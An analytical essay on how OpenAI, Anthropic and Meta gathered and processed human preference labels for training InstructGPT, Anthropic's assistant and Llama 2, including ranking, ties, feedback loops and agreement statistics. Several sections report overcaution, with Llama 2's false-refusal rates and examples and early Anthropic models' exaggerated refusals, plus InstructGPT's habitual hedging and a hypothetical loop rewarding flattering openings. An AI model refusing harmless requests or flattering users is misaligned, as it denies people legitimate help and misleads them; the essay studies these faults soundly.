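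Bai and colleagues believe this taught their models what to avoid without showing them what a good reply looked like. Early models responded to anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A flat refusal probably earns a very good score on red-teaming prompts, and refusing is easier for a model to learn than being helpful. The researchers would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator".

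Anthropic's researchers partly solved the problem of excessive refusals by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the labeling instruction was responsible, since more helpfulness prompts would probably reduce excessive refusals whatever the cause. To test the instruction, they would have needed a second dataset in which red teamers picked the best answer. But in early versions of the task, some labelers found it confusing to provoke bad behavior while choosing the least harmful answer, and they often made mistakes.

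### Meta's separate rules for helpfulness and safety

Meta gave its labelers separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. A helpful answer met the user's request and supplied the information, while a safe one avoided unsafe content. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could therefore be both helpful and unsafe. Labelers working on one task didn't have to weigh it against the other. Meta's researchers had to do that when they chose how to use the scores from their two reward models.

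For the safety comparisons, labelers wrote adversarial prompts, meaning prompts that they thought would draw out an unsafe answer. Meta defined three broad areas of risk:

- **Illicit and criminal activities**, such as terrorism, theft and human trafficking.
- **Hateful and harmful activities**, such as defamation, self-harm and discrimination.
- **Unqualified advice**, such as medical, financial or legal advice.

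Meta also listed ways to disguise a request, including false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. Labelers then chose the safest answer. Under Meta's guidelines, a good answer first dealt with any immediate danger, then explained the risks to the user, then gave further information if possible. This is close to the behavior Anthropic's researchers wanted but had not collected data for. Meta kept revising the guidelines as it identified new risks.

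Meta told labelers writing example answers to put harmlessness ahead of informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first when writing theirs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What labelers favored in training comparisons | Helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness | The more helpful and honest answer, or the more harmful one when red teaming | Helpfulness in one task, safety in the other |
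| How they settled conflicts | A written rule, published only for the final evaluations | Mostly by their own judgment | By following the guidelines for the task at hand |
| Contact with researchers | A shared chat room | Daily Slack messages to select workers | No regular discussion described |

Three of the models' faults are plausibly linked to their labelers' instructions, but the evidence is much stronger for some links than for others.

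### Why InstructGPT hedged

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedges partly because labelers were asked to reward epistemic humility, but they never tested this. The published instructions, which were for the final evaluations, do little to support it and do not mention epistemic humility. In them, OpenAI warned labelers against long or rambling answers and gave the example of a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. "It's not totally clear" would be a bad reply because the answer should correct the false premise. The request to reward humility was presumably in the unpublished training instructions.

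When users asked InstructGPT about a cannonball and a pumpkin, how to shoplift, why liberals are so stupid, and why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it began all four answers with "There is no". OpenAI probably picked some of these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how often the model hedged. But real uncertainty is unlikely to produce the same opening for such different questions, so the phrase looks more like a habit that training had rewarded.

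The hedging may not have come from the instruction. A labeler who doesn't know the answer may prefer a hedge even without being told to, since a vague statement is hard to prove wrong. The labelers' own example answers, which OpenAI used in the first round of training, may also have contained hedges. The answer about socks may also have come from a lack of training questions with false premises. Ouyang and colleagues offer this explanation for the model's habit of going along with such questions.

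Anthropic's model provides a rough comparison, because Anthropic also asked labelers to reward humility. Its answer to the question about socks was that the user must have misunderstood and that eating them wasn't important. Perhaps an instruction to reward humility does less harm when labelers also know to reward the model for contradicting nonsense. But the two models differed in many other ways, and their answers were chosen differently. Bai and colleagues generated 17 answers to each prompt and showed the one their reward model ranked in the middle. They warn that OpenAI's examples were probably picked to display poor behavior. Their model's answer also described sock-eating as an internet joke about new age spirituality, a joke that seems to be made up.

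Some of this caution may have been useful. When the researchers told models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods. GPT-3 was worse at this.

OpenAI could narrow down the cause of the model's hedging by counting hedges before and after reinforcement learning. If the model hedged just as often when it had learned only from the example answers, the labelers' comparisons would be an unlikely source. Testing the instruction itself would require two groups of labelers to judge the same answers, with only one group told to reward humility.

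### Why labelers chose answers with dead links

When Anthropic's labelers preferred answers with dead links, they seem to have gone against the longer instructions, which told them to view any link with great suspicion. The cause of this preference is unknown.

Labelers may not have checked the claims. Anthropic asked them to verify specific ones, but Bai and colleagues say they did not expect much fact-checking. Pay by the task would have discouraged it further. Some labelers may never have opened the page with the warning. Anthropic may also have written the warning after noticing the problem, so many of the choices could predate it.

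Or the links may have had little to do with the choice. If answers with links were usually more detailed and won 60% of comparisons for that reason, labelers would choose answers with dead links more often than not, even if they ignored the links completely. A fair test would show them pairs of answers that differed only in whether they included a dead link. Even if a link did impress labelers, a serious mistake in the other answer might matter more, so choosing the answer with the link could sometimes be right.

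How the labels affected the finished assistant is also uncertain. Anthropic told labelers that the model very often invented websites, but Bai and colleagues don't report whether training made this more common. Their larger models became more truthful on TruthfulQA after training. They presume this is because they told labelers to reward only helpful and honest answers. If so, the labelers followed the instruction well enough to improve honesty in general, even though many accepted a false address.

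### Why Llama 2 refused harmless requests

Meta has the strongest evidence of the three because it changed the training data and measured the result. Its researchers trained six versions of the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied how many of roughly 100,000 safety examples they added, from none to all. They used a classifier to count false refusals, which they defined as refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns.

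False refusals on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from one to eight, still only about 0.05% of answers. Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but were not, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet. On these, the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to about 57, as the share of safety data increased.

Because the amount of helpfulness data stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that adding safety data caused more false refusals. But the safety data cannot account for all of them. The lowest rate, presumably from the model with no safety data, was already 15%, so more than half of the false refusals at the highest rate may have had another cause.

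The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the safety data caused the increase. Labelers who pick the safest answer will often pick a refusal, and if they did so even when a safe and useful answer was available, the model would learn to be too cautious. Meta's rule of putting harmlessness first in written answers could have had the same effect. Meta also left out comparisons in which the labeler had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

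But the model could have learned to refuse too much even if every labeler had chosen correctly. Safety labelers wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, so a word such as "bomb" would have appeared mostly in dangerous requests. A model trained on those examples might learn to refuse harmless requests that contain the word, and Llama 2 did refuse to suggest a "bomb drink" for a party. Meta's researchers observed that the model had trouble with harmless prompts containing words that often occur in unsafe text. If the choice of prompts caused this, more careful labelers would not have corrected it.

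Meta's training methods are a third possible explanation. In context distillation, the researchers told the model to be safe and responsible, collected its answers, and trained it to give the same answers without that instruction. They found that using this method on ordinary prompts could increase false refusals, so they limited it to adversarial ones. They also trained the safety reward model on Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons, which may have passed on some of the caution Anthropic had noticed in its early models.

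Meta's published examples differ on whether the safety reward model favored needless caution. When a user asked what the dessert called "sex in a pan" tastes like, the model trained without safety data described a spicy Thai dish, and the model trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan. Both were wrong, but the safety reward model scored the first answer at 0.53 and the second at 0.92, so it favored the needless warning. In another example, a user told the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The model trained with all the safety data declined, on the grounds that such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting. Its safety score was 0.70, slightly below the 0.74 for a model that accepted, so the reward model's bias toward caution cannot explain that refusal.

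Meta could test whether false refusals come from the labelers' choices or from the selection of prompts by adding harmless requests that contain alarming words and having labelers judge the responses under the same guidelines. If false refusals then fell sharply, the original prompts would be the more likely cause. If labelers preferred refusals even for the harmless requests, the cause would be their judgment or the guidelines.

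## How choices were recorded, multiplied and discarded

After labelers judge answers using written rules, the developer turns their preferences into training examples. One labeler's ranking can become 36 comparisons, and a choice the labeler was unsure about can be discarded. The three companies handled this step differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the training prompts | Customers (80%) and labelers (20%) | The labeler | The labeler |
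| Answers shown | 4 to 9 | 2 | 2 |
| What the labeler recorded | A ranking, with ties allowed | A choice and its strength | A choice and one of four strengths |
| What the company left out | Ties | Choices of the weakest strength | Safety comparisons in which an unsafe answer beat a safe one |

### One ranking, up to 36 comparisons

OpenAI's labelers first took the answers to a prompt one at a time, scoring each from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers from best to worst on a single screen. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine answers to collect comparisons faster. Someone who has already read a prompt and four answers presumably needs little extra time to place a fifth.

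A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts would yield 199,242 comparisons if every ranking had four answers and 1,195,452 if every ranking had nine. Ties reduce both figures. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so they came from about 33,000 separate rankings, roughly one for each prompt.

Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When a labeler ranks nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbors in the list determine the other 28. If the labeler misreads the worst answer and ranks it first, all eight comparisons involving that answer are wrong.

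The variance formula for a group of labelers also works for a group of comparisons. Suppose each pair gives a rough estimate of how much a confident tone improves an answer, and the errors of any two estimates from the same ranking have a correlation of 0.5, a figure invented for illustration. The six pairs from ranking four answers are then worth 1/(0.5 + 0.5/6), or about 1.7 independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from ranking nine are worth about 1.9. Ranking nine answers instead of four produces six times as many comparisons but only about 14% more precision. The extra answers expose the reward model to a wider range of text, but they do little to reduce the influence of one person's taste.

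### Why OpenAI kept each ranking together

OpenAI's researchers found that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit, so it matched the training labels closely but predicted new ones less well. Each answer from a nine-answer ranking then appears in eight pairs, scattered among pairs from other prompts, and the model's parameters are updated each time. After several updates, the model can lower its loss by memorizing whether that answer tends to win or lose, without learning what the labeler liked about it. The reward model was very sensitive to this kind of repetition, and a second pass through the data quickly made its predictions worse.

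The researchers solved the problem by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step. The reward model scored each of the nine answers once, and those scores were used to calculate the loss for all 36 pairs and make one adjustment. Each step covered 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons. This took much less computing power and made the reward model better at predicting unseen comparisons.

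The published loss also divides by the number of pairs in a ranking, which should keep a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Batching by prompt therefore limits the weight of each ranking, but it does not remove a labeler's bias. Suppose three of nine answers sound confident and a labeler ranks them highest for that reason alone. Each of the three beats six plainer answers, so 18 of the 36 pairs favor the confident answer, and all 18 enter the same training step. Higher accuracy in predicting the same team's choices would not reveal this bias.

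### What happens to near-ties

OpenAI encouraged its labelers to mark a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, and dropped the tied pairs from training. Anthropic's labelers used a scale to show how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues kept only choices stronger than the weakest setting and gave them equal weight, regardless of how strong the preference was.

Discarding near-ties makes sense because the basic loss requires a winner, and a labeler who sees no real difference between two answers may pick one at random, which adds noise. But it also loses information, because a near-tie shows that the difference between two answers hardly matters.

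Dropping ties can make a slight shared preference look much stronger. Suppose labelers compare many pairs of answers in which one uses a bulleted list and the other uses paragraphs. They rate 80% of the pairs as equal, prefer the list in 15% and prefer paragraphs in 5%. If the ties are dropped, lists win 75% of the remaining comparisons, and the reward model learns to score them log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 points, higher. If each tie counted as half a win for each side, lists would win only 55% of the time and the gap would be 0.2 points, less than a fifth as large.

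Meta did not allow ties, so labelers had to choose an answer even when they were unsure, although they could mark the choice as "negligibly better/ unsure". If unsure labelers choose at random, their choices work like half-wins and keep the gap near 0.2. But they may all fall back on the same habit, such as picking the longer answer, and then forcing a choice adds a shared error that a tie would have avoided.

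### Conversations steered by one person

An Anthropic labeler wrote a message, picked one of two answers and continued the conversation from the chosen answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the project's 162,000 comparisons came from about 40,000 conversations. Each training example consists of the conversation up to the labeler's latest message and the two possible answers. The reward model reads the whole conversation but learns to score only the final answer.

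Each labeler picked the subject, judged the answers and decided what to ask next, and so had more influence than a labeler at OpenAI, where customers wrote most of the prompts. If a labeler accepted a false claim in one answer and asked a follow-up question based on it, both of the new answers might repeat the claim, leaving no correct answer to choose. The conversation never continued from the rejected answer, so there are no comparisons of what would have followed it.

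Anthropic discouraged its labelers from repeating themselves, and Bai and colleagues suspect that people who had done the task many times drifted toward more esoteric conversations. Meta's labelers also wrote their own prompts, and the dialogues in Meta's data averaged 3.9 turns, so individual labelers had an influence over what they judged similar to that of Anthropic's labelers.

### When earlier labels select later answers

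Anthropic divides its comparisons into three tranches according to which models wrote the answers.

| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to imitate a helpful assistant, before any training on comparisons | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model selecting among its answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
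| Online | Models trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

In the base tranche, labelers saw the model's answers unfiltered. Anthropic then trained a reward model on those labels and used it to choose which answers appeared in the rejection-sampling tranche, usually from 16 candidates. The first labelers' preferences therefore influenced which answers later labelers could compare. This influence was less direct but possibly stronger in the online tranche, because reinforcement learning had already trained the models to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

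Such a loop can hide a bias from the people who might correct it. Suppose one answer in five opens by praising the user's question, and the base labelers slightly liked this. If a labeler sees two answers straight from the model, exactly one contains praise 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the labeler can choose the other. Now suppose each answer shown is the one the reward model scored highest out of 16, and a small bonus for praise decides between otherwise equal candidates. By the same arithmetic as for false citations, 97% of the answers shown then contain praise. Both answers in a pair contain it about 94% of the time, so the labeler can choose between praise and no praise in only about 5% of pairs.

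Real candidate answers differ in many other ways, so a small bonus would usually matter much less than this. But the effect is in the same direction for any trait the reward model favors. Once nearly every answer has the trait, even labelers who dislike it can seldom choose an answer without it.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. To keep some variety in the online data, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several versions of the model at once, each from a different point in training.

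Bai and colleagues also have evidence that the later tranches were useful. In a controlled experiment, they trained one assistant on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base tranche and another on the same number drawn equally from all three tranches. Labelers clearly preferred the second assistant. Both had the same amount of data, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. It may have come partly from the labelers, since Bai and colleagues think labeler quality probably improved during the project. And because labelers judged the result, an assistant that had learned more of their shared tastes would also have done well.

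A reward model trained on all three tranches correctly predicted labelers' choices on 74% of base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online ones. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the later answers were better and therefore harder to tell apart. Choosing answers for their high scores could also explain it, because this leaves pairs with similar scores, which are harder for the reward model to separate whether or not the answers have improved.

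The loop added little to the red-teaming data. About 95% of those comparisons come from the base tranche, and none from models trained by reinforcement learning. If the early red teamers shared a mistaken idea of what was harmful, later labelers had little chance to contradict it.

### Meta's weekly batches

Meta's weekly batches created a similar loop. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model can quickly become inaccurate when the language model starts to write differently, so they wanted new comparisons before each round of training. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more labelers joined and worked faster. The last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons, so later models' answers strongly influenced the final reward models.

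Meta generated the two answers to each prompt with different variants of the model and different randomness settings, to make the answers more diverse. It chose pairs over longer rankings because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. If labelers read a fixed number of answers, showing them two per prompt instead of five covers 2.5 times as many prompts.

Over the 14 batches, the share of choices marked as negligible or unsure rose sharply, while the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models, which made it harder to choose between two good answers. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if training had made the two model variants more alike, including in their faults.

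The answers also grew longer, from an average of 159 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last. A feedback loop could have caused this if labelers preferred longer answers, the reward model learned to score them higher and the next model wrote more of them. Longer answers may also have been needed because Meta asked labelers to start with simple prompts and gradually move to complex ones. The batch averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

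One failure of the loop was easy to notice. For the first few versions of Llama 2, Meta had the reward model pick the best answers from the previous version and trained the next version on those alone. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which Touvron and colleagues say solved the problem. Researchers would be less likely to notice and fix a preference that they shared with the labelers.

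OpenAI's loop was weaker because most of its comparisons involved models trained only on labelers' example answers, and relatively few involved models trained by reinforcement learning. Even so, the people who judged the answers belonged to the same team that wrote the examples. If the examples all had a certain style, few pairs would have included an answer in a different one. OpenAI also used reward-model scores to select the final version of the model trained on the examples.

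### How Meta used the strength of a preference

Meta's labelers described each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The reward model's loss included a margin, m, that depended on this rating:

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m)

The margin sets a higher bar for choices that labelers felt strongly about. Meta tested two sets of values.

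| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Larger margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without a margin, a chosen answer that scores 2 points above the rejected one has a loss of 0.13, so training changes little. With a margin of 3, the same scores give a loss of 1.31, and the gap would have to reach 5 points for the loss to fall to 0.13.

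On Meta's helpfulness test, the margins raised the share of labelers' choices that the reward model predicted correctly from 62.5% to about 63%. The gain was largest for clear preferences, but the larger margins made predictions slightly worse for near-ties.

The margin also changes what a score means. If labelers prefer one kind of answer 70% of the time and every choice carries a margin of 1, whichever answer it favors, the score gap that minimizes the loss grows from 0.85 points to about 1.43. Without a margin, that larger gap would correspond to an 81% chance of winning. Touvron and colleagues observed that the margins pushed scores toward two extremes, especially when they were large. They suggested future work on calibrating the scores, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

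Giving extra weight to strong preferences makes sense if people are more often right when they feel sure, and it should reduce the influence of random choices. But people can also be very sure of a popular misconception. A labeler who believes that humans use only 10% of their brains may well mark an answer that repeats this as significantly better than one that denies it. When the two scores are equal, the larger margin makes that choice push them apart nearly twice as hard as an unsure one (0.95 compared with 0.5). Under Anthropic's equal weighting, the mistake would count the same as any other choice. There is no published evidence on whether Meta's labelers were more often right when they expressed a strong preference.

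### The safety comparisons Meta excluded

In the safety task, Meta's labelers chose the safer answer and also recorded which answers were safe. These labels sort the comparisons into four groups, and Meta kept three of them.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Share of Meta's safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Excluded |

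One argument for the exclusion rule is that Meta had asked labelers to pick the safest response, so anyone who picked an unsafe answer over a safe one had either misclicked or contradicted their own safety labels. Meta also used a separate reward model for helpfulness, and the safety model was mainly meant to recognize unsafe answers. Removing contradictory labels is an ordinary way to clean such data.

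However, Touvron and colleagues give a broader reason for the exclusion, which is their belief that people will also prefer safer responses. The excluded comparisons, in which labelers preferred the response marked unsafe, are the ones that could have counted against this belief. The rule treats them all as mistakes. Some probably were, but a labeler might also have thought that the supposedly safe answer was a useless refusal, or that the supposedly unsafe one was harmless in context.

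Meta does not report how many comparisons it excluded. The count would have been a rough measure of how often labelers contradicted themselves or the guidelines. A low number would have suggested careful work. If the number was high and the same kinds of prompts kept appearing, the safety guidelines might have conflicted with what labelers considered a good answer.

The rule also makes the remaining data look unanimous. Suppose labelers preferred the safe answer to an unsafe one in 18 of every 20 comparisons. A reward model trained on all 20 would learn a gap of about 2.2 points between the safe and unsafe answers. Without the 2 exceptions, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so only the end of training limits it. Besides using labelers' safety labels to filter comparisons, Meta used them to train the reward model directly, by adding a term to the loss for classifying answers as safe or unsafe.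 With this term, the model flagged 90.4% of the unsafe answers in a test, up from 73.0%.

Two answers that Meta published show where the rule might matter. One explained how a Ponzi scheme works and how the organizers set it up, and warned that such schemes are illegal. The safety reward model gave it 0.21, while the helpfulness model gave it 0.98. The other refused to help a user sell customers cars that don't run, and scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Most people would want the refusal in the second case. But encyclopedias contain explanations like the first, and a labeler could reasonably prefer it to a refusal. If the labeler had also followed a strict guideline and marked the explanation unsafe, Meta would have discarded that preference. Meta chose these examples to illustrate the conflict between its two reward models, so they don't show how often this happened.

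Under this rule, the reward model could still learn to prefer a useful reply to a refusal, because both answers were safe in nearly half of the safety comparisons and labelers were free to choose the useful one. Meta also trained the safety model on a mixture containing 10% helpfulness comparisons, and found that they especially improved its predictions for pairs of safe answers. Any harm from the exclusion would therefore be greatest where the safety label itself was doubtful, because when a labeler marked a harmless answer as unsafe but still preferred it over a safe one, that comparison was left out of training.

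## Reported agreement and robustness checks, and what each can detect

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published figures on how often people agreed about model answers, and all tested their reward models on comparisons left out of training. These figures reveal random errors well, but they reveal errors that people share much less well, because shared errors look like agreement.

### The published figures

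| Company | People compared | What they judged | Number of items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Labelers who produced training data, with one another | Model answers, from an unspecified stage of the project | Not reported | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| OpenAI | Held-out labelers, with one another | Model answers, from an unspecified stage of the project | Not reported | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Researchers with labelers | Test comparisons from the base and rejection-sampling tranches | About 320 | About 63% |
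| Meta | Three raters with one another | Which of two models gave the better answer, on a seven-point scale | Over 4,000 prompts | Gwet's AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Meta | Three raters with one another | How safe one answer was, on a five-point scale | About 2,000 prompts | Gwet's AC2 of 0.70 to 0.95 |

The held-out labelers are OpenAI's unscreened second group, which produced no training data.

The margins on OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many comparisons were used to calculate them. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, like the error bars in the InstructGPT paper, they correspond to about 3,400 independent comparisons for the training labelers and 4,000 for the held-out ones. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so the real numbers could be quite different.

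Anthropic's figure is much less precise. With 320 items, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so the true rate could be from 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues also suspect the sample was poor, because their reward model predicted labelers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

Meta's agreement figures come from evaluations of finished models, not from the 1.4 million comparisons that trained its reward models. Meta says people agreed more often on those comparisons when the two answers were clearly different, but gives no numbers.

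### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Anthropic's 63% is how often its labelers agreed with its researchers. OpenAI measured how often labelers agreed with one another, after they had read the same instructions and used the same chat room. Bai and colleagues call their 63% poor compared with InstructGPT, but the InstructGPT paper does not report the comparable figure, which is how often the hired labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers.

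Agreement depends at least as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the labelers. Suppose two labelers agree on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If half the pairs are easy, they agree 75% of the time. If only a tenth are easy, they agree 63% of the time, although neither is less careful. Meta's evaluations show this effect, with agreement near the bottom of the range when the two models were evenly matched, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one was clearly better.

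The companies also treated near-ties differently. Anthropic's test set includes only comparisons in which the labeler expressed more than the weakest preference. This should have raised agreement, which makes the 63% agreement rate look worse. OpenAI encouraged ties but doesn't explain how it counted cases where one labeler marked a tie and another picked a winner.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose between two answers by flipping coins will agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement rescales the rate so that guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

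κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement rate and c is the rate expected by chance. When each side of a two-way choice wins half the time, c is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2p − 1. The 72.6% for InstructGPT's training labelers becomes about 0.45, the 77.3% for its held-out labelers becomes about 0.55, and Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26.

The correction makes some comparisons fairer. Agreement between researchers in OpenAI's 2019 project was slightly better than InstructGPT's after correction, at 0.47 against 0.45. Their raw agreement was lower, at 60% against 72.6%, but they were choosing among four texts, which makes agreement by chance less likely.

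Chance-corrected agreement also depends on how often labelers are assumed to choose each option. If InstructGPT's labelers chose ties as often as they chose each side, chance agreement would be one third instead of one half, and the 72.6% raw agreement would correct to 0.59 instead of 0.45.

These values also cannot be compared with Meta's 0.37 to 0.55, because Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently and counts ratings that are close together on the scale as partial agreement. The difference between methods can be very large when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters each mark 95% of answers as safe and agree on 93% of all answers. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar chance-corrected measure, estimates chance agreement as 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, which gives a kappa of only 0.26. The two-category version of Gwet's statistic estimates it as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05,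 or 0.095, which gives 0.92.

Meta reports that raters' agreement on the safety of Llama 2's answers averaged 0.92 on Gwet's statistic. The raters considered nearly all of those answers safe, and agreement was lower for models that gave more unsafe answers. Unsafe answers may be harder to rate, but the average for Llama 2 may also be high partly because raters rarely had anything to disagree about. Meta says it chose Gwet's statistic because it was the most stable across different kinds of measurement, which is a reasonable ground, but a reader used to kappa could overestimate what 0.92 shows.

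### Why agreement leaves accuracy open

If every pair had a right answer and labelers' errors were independent, the agreement rate would reveal their accuracy. Two labelers who are each right with probability a agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that each labeler is right 84% of the time.

Now suppose that both labelers always choose the wrong answer on some share s of the pairs, perhaps because they believe the same misconception, and that their errors on the rest are independent. They agree on all of the first group, so:

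p = s + (1 − s)[b² + (1 − b)²]

where b is their accuracy on the remaining pairs. Their overall accuracy is (1 − s)b. The same agreement rate of 72.6% fits very different levels of accuracy.

| Pairs on which both labelers make the same mistake | Accuracy on the other pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| 5% | 83% | 78% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% |
| 20% | 78% | 62% |

The ambiguity affects how to read OpenAI's most surprising result, that the unscreened held-out labelers agreed with one another more often than the screened training labelers (77.3% versus 72.6%). If the margins are right, the difference is too large to be plausible as sampling error. If the held-out labelers' errors were independent, they would be 87% accurate, slightly better than the training labelers. But they would have the same agreement rate and be only 69% accurate if they all made the same mistake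 on 17% of pairs and were as accurate as the training labelers on the rest. Another possible explanation is that they judged easier pairs. Ouyang and colleagues describe both rates as quite high and do not explain the difference.

Comparing labelers with someone outside the group is more informative than comparing them with one another. Researchers who always knew the right answer would agree with the labelers 84% of the time if the labelers' errors were independent, and 73% of the time if the labelers all made the same error on a tenth of the pairs. The labelers would agree with one another 72.6% of the time in both cases. The test requires measuring both kinds of agreement on the same pairs, and neither the InstructGPT paper nor Anthropic's reports both.

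Anthropic's 63% agreement rate at least comes from comparing the labelers with outsiders, the company's researchers, but researchers make mistakes too. If the researchers were always right, the labelers would be right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement must also be about taste, where neither side is wrong.

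Anthropic's researchers also compared their own choices with those of the company's reward models. The largest model's choices matched theirs slightly more often than the labelers' did, although it had learned only from labelers. Averaging out some of the labelers' random errors during training would produce this result. If random errors had caused all the disagreement and the model had learned its task well, the improvement could have been large. A small improvement is consistent with preferences the labelers shared, weaknesses in the reward model and inconsistency among the researchers. With only 320 items, it may also be due to chance.

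### How much disagreement is error

A low agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean careless labeling either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two later datasets in which several labelers judged every pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judgments each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five labelers scored both answers in each from 1 to 5. The researchers found agreement of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. So the low values for earlier projects are not unusual, although the measures differ.

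Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and factual errors and other defects in the answers to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements come from labelers' different tastes and readings of the prompt, and that treating them as random noise is a mistake.

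If the same was true of InstructGPT, much of the 27% disagreement among its training labelers was harmless, and telling them to prefer short answers would have raised agreement without making any label more accurate. But the studies used different people and models, so the shares may differ for InstructGPT. A sample of disputed pairs also leaves out every pair on which all the labelers made the same mistake.

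Reward model scores tend to give little sign of such disputes. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict the 1-to-5 scores. It scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on pairs that labelers agreed about and 1.22 points apart on disputed pairs.

### Why Anthropic gave up gold labels and peer review

Researchers usually monitor labelers by first labeling a small set of examples carefully themselves, producing what are called gold labels. They mix these examples into everyone's work and give some other items to several people. They then score each labeler on agreement with the gold labels and with colleagues. This scoring gives labelers an incentive to copy the researchers, and beginners an incentive to copy more experienced labelers.

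Bai and colleagues found this hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. When labelers write their own messages and choose which answer to continue from, no two see the same pairs, so there is no natural overlap on which to score agreement. The quality of a conversation also depends on its topic, how well the labeler writes and which model is answering.

The peer review that Anthropic tried instead penalized people who discussed difficult subjects. With the easy and hard pairs described earlier, a labeler whose conversations produced mostly hard pairs might score 63%, while an equally careful colleague with easier pairs might score 75%. Scores for reviewing were no more useful, so Anthropic did not use either measure to filter labelers. Bai and colleagues note that their results did not require sophisticated quality controls, and they expected to find better methods later.

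Abandoning these measures meant losing gold labels, which could have revealed mistakes that most labelers made and researchers did not, such as choosing answers with broken links. But gold labels could not have revealed the researchers' own mistakes, and rewarding labelers for matching the gold labels would have spread those mistakes through the team. A company could avoid most of that spread by using gold labels only to measure shared errors, without telling labelers their scores or basing pay on them. Anthropic's comparison of 320 items was close to this, but Anthropic published only the overall rate, with no breakdown of what the two sides disagreed about.

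### Tests with labelers outside the training group

OpenAI's held-out labelers also judged the finished models. They preferred every size of InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but conclude that the models had not simply overfitted to the training labelers' preferences.

The held-out labelers should have liked InstructGPT's answers less if the model had learned a style that only its training labelers liked, whether because those labelers had written the example answers or because the screening test had selected people with a particular taste. The two groups' judgments were similar, which is good evidence that the model's advantage did not depend on who the training labelers were.

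The held-out labelers came from the same vendors as the training labelers, and there is no sign that they worked under different instructions. Any popular misconception or preference common among such workers would have influenced both groups. The comparison was also very coarse. GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. A person who disliked InstructGPT's hedging could still prefer it to a GPT-3 answer that described a pumpkin as a magnet. A more sensitive test would have shown both groups pairs of answers that differed only in how much they hedged.

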